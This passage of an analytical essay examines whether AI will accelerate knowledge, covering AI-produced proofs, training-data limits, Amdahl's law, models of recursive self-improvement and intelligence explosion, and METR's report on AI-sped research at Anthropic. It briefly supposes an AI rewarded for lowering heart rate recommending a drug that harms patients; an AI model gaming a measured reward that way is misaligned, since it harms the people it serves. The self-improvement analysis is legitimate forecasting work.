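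OpenAI announced more results on 26 October. It published a Lean proof against the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the proof, but say that their involvement does not certify it (SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*). OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It is keeping that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists study it, so outsiders have no reason yet to count the result as knowledge.

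There is also some disagreement about how original the results are. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has begun to look for new methods in 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, but the results are provisional.

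A theorem that combines old ideas is still new knowledge, and much human mathematics is of this kind. But if machines mainly combine existing ideas, they could quickly work through the problems that can be solved this way and then slow down, with most of what is learnable still unknown. A burst of solved problems in 2026 could therefore be followed by a long period of slower progress.

### Weaker evidence from other sciences

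In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If so, people already knew at least part of the discovery, as with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. Publication dates also aren't enough to establish what a model found by itself, since users can give it unpublished findings.

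In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the contrast with mathematics is plausible. An agent can find out in minutes whether a proof passes the checker. In most research, it also has to choose a worthwhile question, decide what would count as evidence, and notice when a tidy result means nothing. No program can reliably check whether it has done these things well.

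### The supply of human text

Machines have learned mostly from human writing, which is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this estimate after finding that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can learn from the same text several times. They put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

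The date when training sets would exhaust the stock of text doesn't depend much on the stock's size. Llama 3's training set was about a twentieth of the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. If training sets grew by a factor of two and a half each year, they would reach that estimate in a little over three years. A stock three times as large would last only about another 14 months.

Running out of text would mainly limit how machines catch up with people. By then they would have learned from most of what people have written publicly, and what remained would be private records, skills nobody has written down, and things nobody yet knows. Developers can have models write more text, but it adds knowledge only if something other than the model checks it. A model trained on its own unchecked medical articles, for example, will learn its own mistakes.

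The unwritten skills, which Qi calls know-how, are harder to replace. AI systems could learn them by working in real laboratories, as he proposes, but only as fast as the laboratory work allows. All the other copies of a system could then use what one copy had learned.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a more general answer in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data can't take machines far beyond human knowledge, and that the gains from imitating people are slowing in mathematics, coding and science. They conclude that future systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

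Silver and Sutton want such a system to differ from a chatbot in four ways. It would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act on the world directly, for example by running software or controlling instruments. Its goals would depend on measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, rather than on whether a person liked its answer. And it would learn to plan by observing consequences, so it would not have to reason as people do.

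Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more by attempting proofs and having Lean check them. These new examples were reliable because Lean's checks don't depend on the opinion of a model or a person. In 2024, AlphaProof helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

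Learning from experience makes up for the shortage of text where feedback is quick and clear, as in chess, programming and formal mathematics. But even a machine that learns quickly would have to wait for the results of a trial of a drug to prevent dementia, because participants may have to take the drug for years before anyone can tell whether it works.

Simulation can help only as far as the simulator is accurate. Engineers can test thousands of wing shapes in a day using a program that models air flow, because physicists understand air flow well. Researchers can't build an equally good simulator of the ageing brain until they have learned much of what they would run a trial to find out. Measured results can also mislead. An AI system rewarded for lowering heart rate might recommend a drug that does so but harms the patient in other ways.

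### The part of research that cannot be shortened

Suppose 20% of the time a research project takes can't be shortened. If machines speed up the other 80% by a factor of s, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/s of its original time. With s = 10, that is 0.28, so the project is only about 3.6 times as fast. However large s becomes, the project still takes at least 20% of its original time, so it can't become more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

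| Speed of everything else | 1% fixed | 20% fixed | 60% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 50 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 5 | 1.7 |

In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economics writer Matt Clancy compares invention as a whole to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished. In his example, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the tasks that remain. With population growth of 0.7%, the workforce on each of those tasks grows by 3% a year and doubles about every 23 years. If each advance in technology takes twice as much work as the last, advances come every 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

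His conclusion depends on every task being essential. If a machine could make the same discovery with a tenth of the experiments, by choosing them better and analysing them more thoroughly, the fixed part would shrink. Clancy accepts this but thinks the tasks only people can do will remain an important bottleneck for many kinds of innovation.

The five-times limit also applies to how long one project takes, not to how many projects can run at once. A hundred laboratories can each run a five-year experiment and produce a hundred results in five years. But they can't finish a chain of ten such experiments in less than fifty years if each one depends on the result of the last. Parallel work also needs laboratories, materials and volunteers, which are harder to copy than software.

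Mathematics has almost no fixed part of this kind. Finding an idea and testing it can both be done by calculation, so a faster computer speeds up both. People still take time to understand the results, and 28 Fields medallists have warned that AI companies' use of open problems as tests could close off lines of research without adding understanding. But for the four premises, a correct proof that a machine has and can use already counts as knowledge, even if people take longer to benefit from it.

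Medicine is close to the opposite case. If a new drug takes 12 years to develop, including eight years of trials in people, instant laboratory work would make the process only one and a half times as fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even those 11 months were very fast by normal standards, because the company and the government overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and the disease was so widespread that enough people were soon infected to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The time needed for trials can therefore shrink, but better reasoning alone won't eliminate it.

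Whether this rules out premise 3 depends on what "soon" means. Suppose people alone would need 10,000 years to learn the rest of medicine. If 20% of that time cannot be shortened, machines would still need at least 2,000 years, and nobody alive today would see the work finished. But if the whole history of life were scaled down to one year, 10,000 years would take 79 seconds and 2,000 years would take 16. On that scale, the rise would be nearly complete "soon" even without machines, and AI would barely change the date. AI matters most to the claim that the turning point falls within a human lifetime, and that is also the claim slow experiments weaken most.

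## Whether AI progress speeds itself up

Slow experiments hold back most sciences, but much of AI research consists of writing software and testing it on computers. Machines could therefore speed up AI research before they speed up medicine. Faster AI research would produce better machines, which could speed up the research further. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback loop.

A weak form of the loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote all their own code, then got short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that can write entire files. A lasting upturn would need a loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

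Researchers often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Recursive self-improvement has already happened in the first sense, but AI doesn't yet improve itself without human help.

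*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that a system has "recursive gain" if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Suppose a model needs 100 days of computing to find a way to make training 10% cheaper. If its successor needs 90 days to find the next 10%, that is a recursive gain. If the successor needs 120 days, it isn't, but progress can still speed up, because a company that has doubled its computers will finish the harder step sooner.

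### Three cases of one equation

The growth equation X′ = gX^φ can describe AI's effect on its own progress if X is AI capability. The exponent φ then measures how strongly current capability affects further progress. Human effort and computing power are held fixed, so any speed-up comes from the AI itself.

Under this equation, the time a doubling takes is proportional to X^(1−φ), so each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

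| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten together | First twenty together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

When φ is 1.2, the doublings take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on years, which adds up to about 7.7 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so capability reaches infinity in the formula. When φ is 0.8, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable in all three cases, so a loop too weak to cause an explosion could still transform AI within a few decades.

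No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so φ can stay above 1 only for a limited time. It could also start below 1 and rise as AI takes over more of the research. A measurement of φ this year would therefore be weak evidence of its value after another ten doublings.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky says the central question is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, pulling out a control rod raised the neutron level, but the level soon settled. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

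The timing of the neutrons also mattered. About 0.6% of them came from slower decays, and without these k would have been only 0.9946. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately with k at 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, software improvements are like the fast neutrons because a developer can use them almost at once, while improvements that need new chip factories are like the slow ones.

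Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes:

- Fizzle (k below 1): each improvement leads to a smaller one, and self-improvement soon runs out.
- Combustion (k slightly above 1): AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.
- Explosion (k far above 1): a machine improves itself faster than anyone can build factories.

The argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle is that many computing tasks need exponentially more work for each equal gain. For example, if the return on an amount of work is its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work bring a return of 6.908. Adding that return to the 1,000 units raises the next return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

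A loop with k below 1 can still make progress much faster, as long as outside effort continues. Suppose that people and new computers provide one unit of improvement a month, and each unit eventually leads to k more through better AI. The monthly total levels off at 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), rather than accelerating indefinitely. With k at 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without the loop, and with k at 0.9 it becomes ten times as fast.

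Yudkowsky expects strong returns, partly because of how quickly hominid brains improved. He also argues that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computers to build larger brains or faster neurons, whereas a machine could do the equivalent. This is a reason to expect machine progress to follow a different curve from human progress, but it doesn't give a value for k. He accepts that nobody understands minds well enough for a calculation like Fermi's, and asks researchers to state their assumed returns exactly, so that past observations can rule some out.

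### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they have evidence for. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims this unusual need especially strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

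First, good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies had to put far more people and money into research. Thorstad says machines will face this difficulty too, because it lies in the problems themselves.

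Second, a single slow component can limit the speed of the whole system, as Amdahl's law describes. Third, hardware faces physical limits. By 2019, the transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly causes overheating.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which he finds hard to believe.

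He also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that a given increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer and the average person did not, although Turing was only somewhat more able. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

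The fall in research productivity is strong evidence that a fixed research staff makes slower and slower progress. But in the feedback loop, better AI has the same effect as adding researchers or making them better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits φ into two parts: the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of finding new ones, and the extra research that better AI can do. If the first part is 0.4 and the second is 0.7, φ is 1.1 and growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first part is well below 1. Thorstad's evidence is about this part, so it doesn't show whether the sum exceeds 1.

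The argument from linear performance depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected ratio of wins to losses by about ten, so steady growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon, first published after his article, is a good candidate. Still, a machine that can do tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. The most useful scale for studying the feedback loop would be how much each gain in capability speeds up AI research, but that is the quantity researchers know least about.

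Thorstad's demand for evidence of *sustained* growth is harder to answer. A strong loop today could weaken long before AI has improved a thousandfold.

### Better software on the same chips

The fastest version of the loop would improve only software, since developers can copy a better program immediately but need years to build a chip factory. Tom Davidson, who studies this case at the non-profit research group Forethought, thinks the biggest innovations in AI may come from fewer than a hundred top researchers. A company whose AI could match them might run thousands or millions of copies of it.

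According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Davidson's estimates include a possible thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. Capabilities would have to double about every five weeks for that to happen. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests a much smaller effect, with progress 2 to 20 times as fast as before.

"A thousandfold" is also hard to interpret without a unit. One common unit is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that efficiency has been tripling every year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. If Davidson means efficiency, his scenario would squeeze roughly six years of software progress into one.

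Daniel Eth and Davidson studied past progress in AI software for Forethought in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that new ideas alone don't speed up the search for further ideas enough to sustain an acceleration. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on how much automated researchers would add.

Those researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, each could use only a thousandth as much computing for experiments. Cleverer researchers might learn more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much computing power this could replace. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried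 to measure this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

Many improvements in software also work best on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until T also rises. Real software is probably less extreme, but a sudden advance in algorithms could have much of its effect only years later, as computing power catches up.

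The loop could stall even within software if AI is good at improving only some parts of it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI reduces the cost of one to almost nothing. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". It would look like the start of an explosion until the other process became the bottleneck.

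Running more copies may help less than Davidson's scenario suggests. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents help solve many problems quickly but help much less with solving harder ones. He admits that there have been few experiments.

The world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. But this part of the loop is slower, because it depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

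### Measures of capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It has stayed close to that faster pace, without a second clear upturn. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

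AI research by AI probably didn't cause that upturn, because coding agents that could help much with research came later. Epoch AI says the upturn came when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and to spend more computing on each answer. One of Epoch AI's four measures shows no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may depend less on the skills that recent training has improved.

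An upturn from a new training method can also be temporary. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it takes up a small share of the company's computing, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing.

METR's time horizon is a more intuitive measure, because it compares AI systems with the working time of skilled people. METR gives a system tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which it succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, gives this series for leading models:

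| Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | about 6 hours |
| 2026, by May | about 12 hours |

In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up around 2024. However, a model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

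The measure stopped being useful for the newest models in the spring of 2026. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks can't give reliable readings above that. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the system fails. If the system succeeds at nearly all of them, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. So we can't tell from these horizons whether progress sped up again in 2026, when a feedback loop would be most likely to show.

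### Measures of AI's own contribution

Anthropic has tried to measure this feedback loop more directly. In September 2026, it said that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Claude helped make the ratings behind these figures, so they may contain systematic errors. Anthropic also said that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

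These two findings are compatible because the share of research tasks AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly. The actual effect could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%, or smaller if people had to spend time checking its work.

People who answer surveys about how much AI speeds up their work can't easily judge how long a task would have taken without it. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Value can rise less than speed because someone who can write programs three times as fast may write more programs that are less important. Anthropic's employees later estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity with the company's newest internal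 model. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

The best evidence so far of a second upturn comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026, for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that capabilities on well-defined tasks also grew about twice as fast, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

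METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training didn't start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. People still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon matter more.

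Outsiders can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped competitors go faster too. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see.

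The upturn is also hard to find in public data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at released models could reasonably see a single jump and no change in the trend. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. The result also depends on which index is used. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks.

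METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows by 1%
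- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves by 1%

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first, how much efficiency rises with research effort, is estimated at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The third, how much capability rises with efficiency, is estimated at about 6.5, on a scale where each point on Epoch AI's index multiplies capability by about 2.7. The second would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

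They estimated the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

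The researchers conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The estimate is fragile because it combines survey answers with growth rates from different years, and two of them call it a very loose first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI researchers, and stresses that returns diminish at every stage. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view after finding that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. For the opposing view, Smith cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that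 AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and many attempts recently turned very weak systems into very strong ones within a few years.

METR's November report makes Naam's estimate look too low. If the loop needs to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, its present strength, k, is between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. By the formula 1/(1 − k), it would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster. Doubling the pace would require a strength of about 0.5, or roughly 0.4 if AI caused only 80% of the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% a point implies a strength of almost 0.6, which would make progress about 2.4 times as fast.

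So the pace of AI progress could double without an intelligence explosion having begun. Progress would still depend on growing numbers of people and chips, and would slow if they stopped growing. This calculation is only a rough check, because it assumes that the strength of the loop is constant and that its effects have had time to build up. The result is also sensitive to the loop's strength. An increase from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace again, and in the formula the pace grows without limit as the strength approaches 1.

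Forecasters disagree about how soon that could happen. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. By May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI could fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a September 2026 paper reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than twenty researchers made a more tentative claim, that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

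METR's report then changed some people's minds. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI progress would be fairly smooth, but he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). METR saw no sign of an important bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

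The data therefore show a clear rise in the growth rate of AI capabilities around 2024, and probably another at Anthropic since late 2025. The 2024 rise has lasted more than two years, but new training methods explain it better than self-improvement does. The rise at Anthropic is the first good evidence that using AI to do AI research has noticeably sped up AI progress, but about a year of partly secret data from one company is too little to establish a lasting change.

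### Faster AI and the growth of knowledge

Even a lasting upturn in AI capabilities would not necessarily be an upturn in total knowledge, because a model with a higher benchmark score has usually just learned more of what people already know. The methods that raised the score are new knowledge, even if a company keeps them secret, but they are a very small part of everything people are learning.

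The loop can also speed up without making machines much better at other kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI system might keep finding cheaper ways to train models while remaining poor at planning a clinical trial or noticing that a historian has misread a source.

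A shortage of good training data could make AI progress uneven across fields. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that AI can make its own training data for mathematics, but not as easily for fields where answers are hard to check. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) questions the common assumption that AI systems better than people in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated.

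The split might not last. A system that optimises algorithms could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in medicine and history as much as in programming. Progress would then spread quickly from narrow tasks to broad ones. Nobody has shown that this is about to happen, but it is the most direct way a faster AI index could speed up the growth of knowledge.

For now, AI probably does too little of the world's research for its speed to change the total much. If AI produced 5% of new knowledge one year and doubled its output the next, total output would rise by only 5% if nothing else changed. Economic evidence also suggests that AI's effects spread slowly. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

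To show that knowledge is growing faster, researchers would have to count discoveries from before and after AI became useful, using the same standard of importance and correctness for both. The count would have to rise in many fields, because open problems in mathematics are only a small part of what remains to be learned. So far, AI seems to have produced a sudden increase only in mathematics, and experts are still checking those results.

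## Whether such a turning point could happen only once

If researchers counted discoveries carefully and found a sharp rise in every field, the present would be a turning point, but not necessarily a unique one. People who call the rise of AI unique can mean that it is larger than any earlier change, that nothing like it can happen again, or that it determines how everything afterwards goes.

### Largest, unrepeatable or decisive

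An event can be unique in one of these ways without being unique in the others. The 1960 earthquake in Chile is the largest that instruments have recorded, but it did not change the world much, and a larger one could still happen. Nobody can repeat the first ascent of Everest, but it was neither a huge change nor a decisive one.

In October 1962, Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, refused to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If his refusal prevented a nuclear war, it may have been decisive for everything since. Yet it did not visibly change any growth curve, and a false alarm in 1983 put another Soviet officer in a similar position.

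Premise 4, that there is only so much to learn, is a reason to think the rise cannot be repeated, but none of the four premises implies that it is decisive. A civilisation that had learned everything could still choose what to do with its knowledge, and could change its mind repeatedly.

### Compared with language, farming, writing and industry

Whether AI would be the largest change so far depends on how we measure size. One measure is how many times faster growth becomes. By Hanson's rough estimates, farming made growth about 250 times faster and industry about 140 times faster. The world economy now grows about 3.5% a year, so it doubles in about 20 years. AI would have to shorten that doubling time to about 29 days to match farming, or about 52 days to match industry.

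Forecasts of AI-driven growth are often much lower than that. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a report that calls growth "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, but 30% is only about eight times today's rate, so the speed-up could be smaller than those that came with farming and industry.

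AI looks much more like a unique turning point if we measure growth in absolute terms, but so would almost any recent change. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. The same is true of any quantity that has more than doubled in that time. In a long series of doublings, each one adds about as much as everything before it, so the latest is always the largest so far.

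Counting discoveries also favours recent times. Karnofsky notes in *This Can't Go On* that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He admits that such books may favour the recent past, though he thinks the overall impression is right. Page counts also don't measure the size of a change, so one page on stone tools may cover a bigger change than fifty pages on chemistry.

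Language ranks first if we judge changes by how much else depended on them. Farmers, scribes and engineers all needed it, and today's language models could not exist without it. This measure favours early events as strongly as absolute growth favours late ones, because later inventions have had less time to make others possible.

Writing shows that a new way of handling information can be important long before most people use it. Scribes were writing more than 5,000 years ago, but most of the world's adults still couldn't read in 1800. Farming also spread slowly, reaching Britain only about 6,000 years ago. If AI spreads much faster than either, its effects will be easier to notice, but they won't necessarily be larger in the end.

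### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly too. By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will unfold over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

They distinguish new AI methods from useful products, and both from the changes people make to use those products well. Each step has its own obstacles. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains took about forty years, because owners had to give each machine its own motor, rearrange the building to suit the work, and train people differently.

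Safety concerns slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but an independent study found it missed two-thirds of cases. They also warn that the number of users can overstate how much people rely on AI. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

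More recent data on firms fit this account fairly well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising in a straight line, or in about three and a half years if it follows a logistic curve towards 100%.

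Either would be much faster than the electrification of factories, but far too slow for a transformation within months. The comparison may overstate AI's relative speed, because the Census figure counts any firm that uses AI, while the forty years for electricity include rebuilding the factories. A firm that uses a chatbot only to edit letters presumably counts as much as one that has reorganised all its work.

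Programming is a better test of what happens after adoption, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not increase correspondingly.

By the highest figure, programmers were 2.8 times as active but produced only 1.3 times as many releases. Under Amdahl's law, these numbers are consistent if AI did not speed up about 64% of the work behind a release, such as testing, reviewing code or deciding what to build. Programmers might also have put more code into each release, or started projects they had not yet finished. The data on downloads suggest a further limit, since people don't have more time to try new software just because there is more of it.

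These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy so far, but they don't show that the slow pace will last. If AI systems learned to do the testing and reviewing as well, the share of work they can't speed up would shrink, and releases could rise quickly.

Slow adoption is also weaker evidence about the growth of knowledge than about the growth of the economy, because a correct proof adds to knowledge even if no firm uses it. An AI company can use its own systems in research long before a hospital or bank approves them. So AI could be a normal technology in most workplaces and still cause an exceptional rise in discovery.

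### How long fast growth can last

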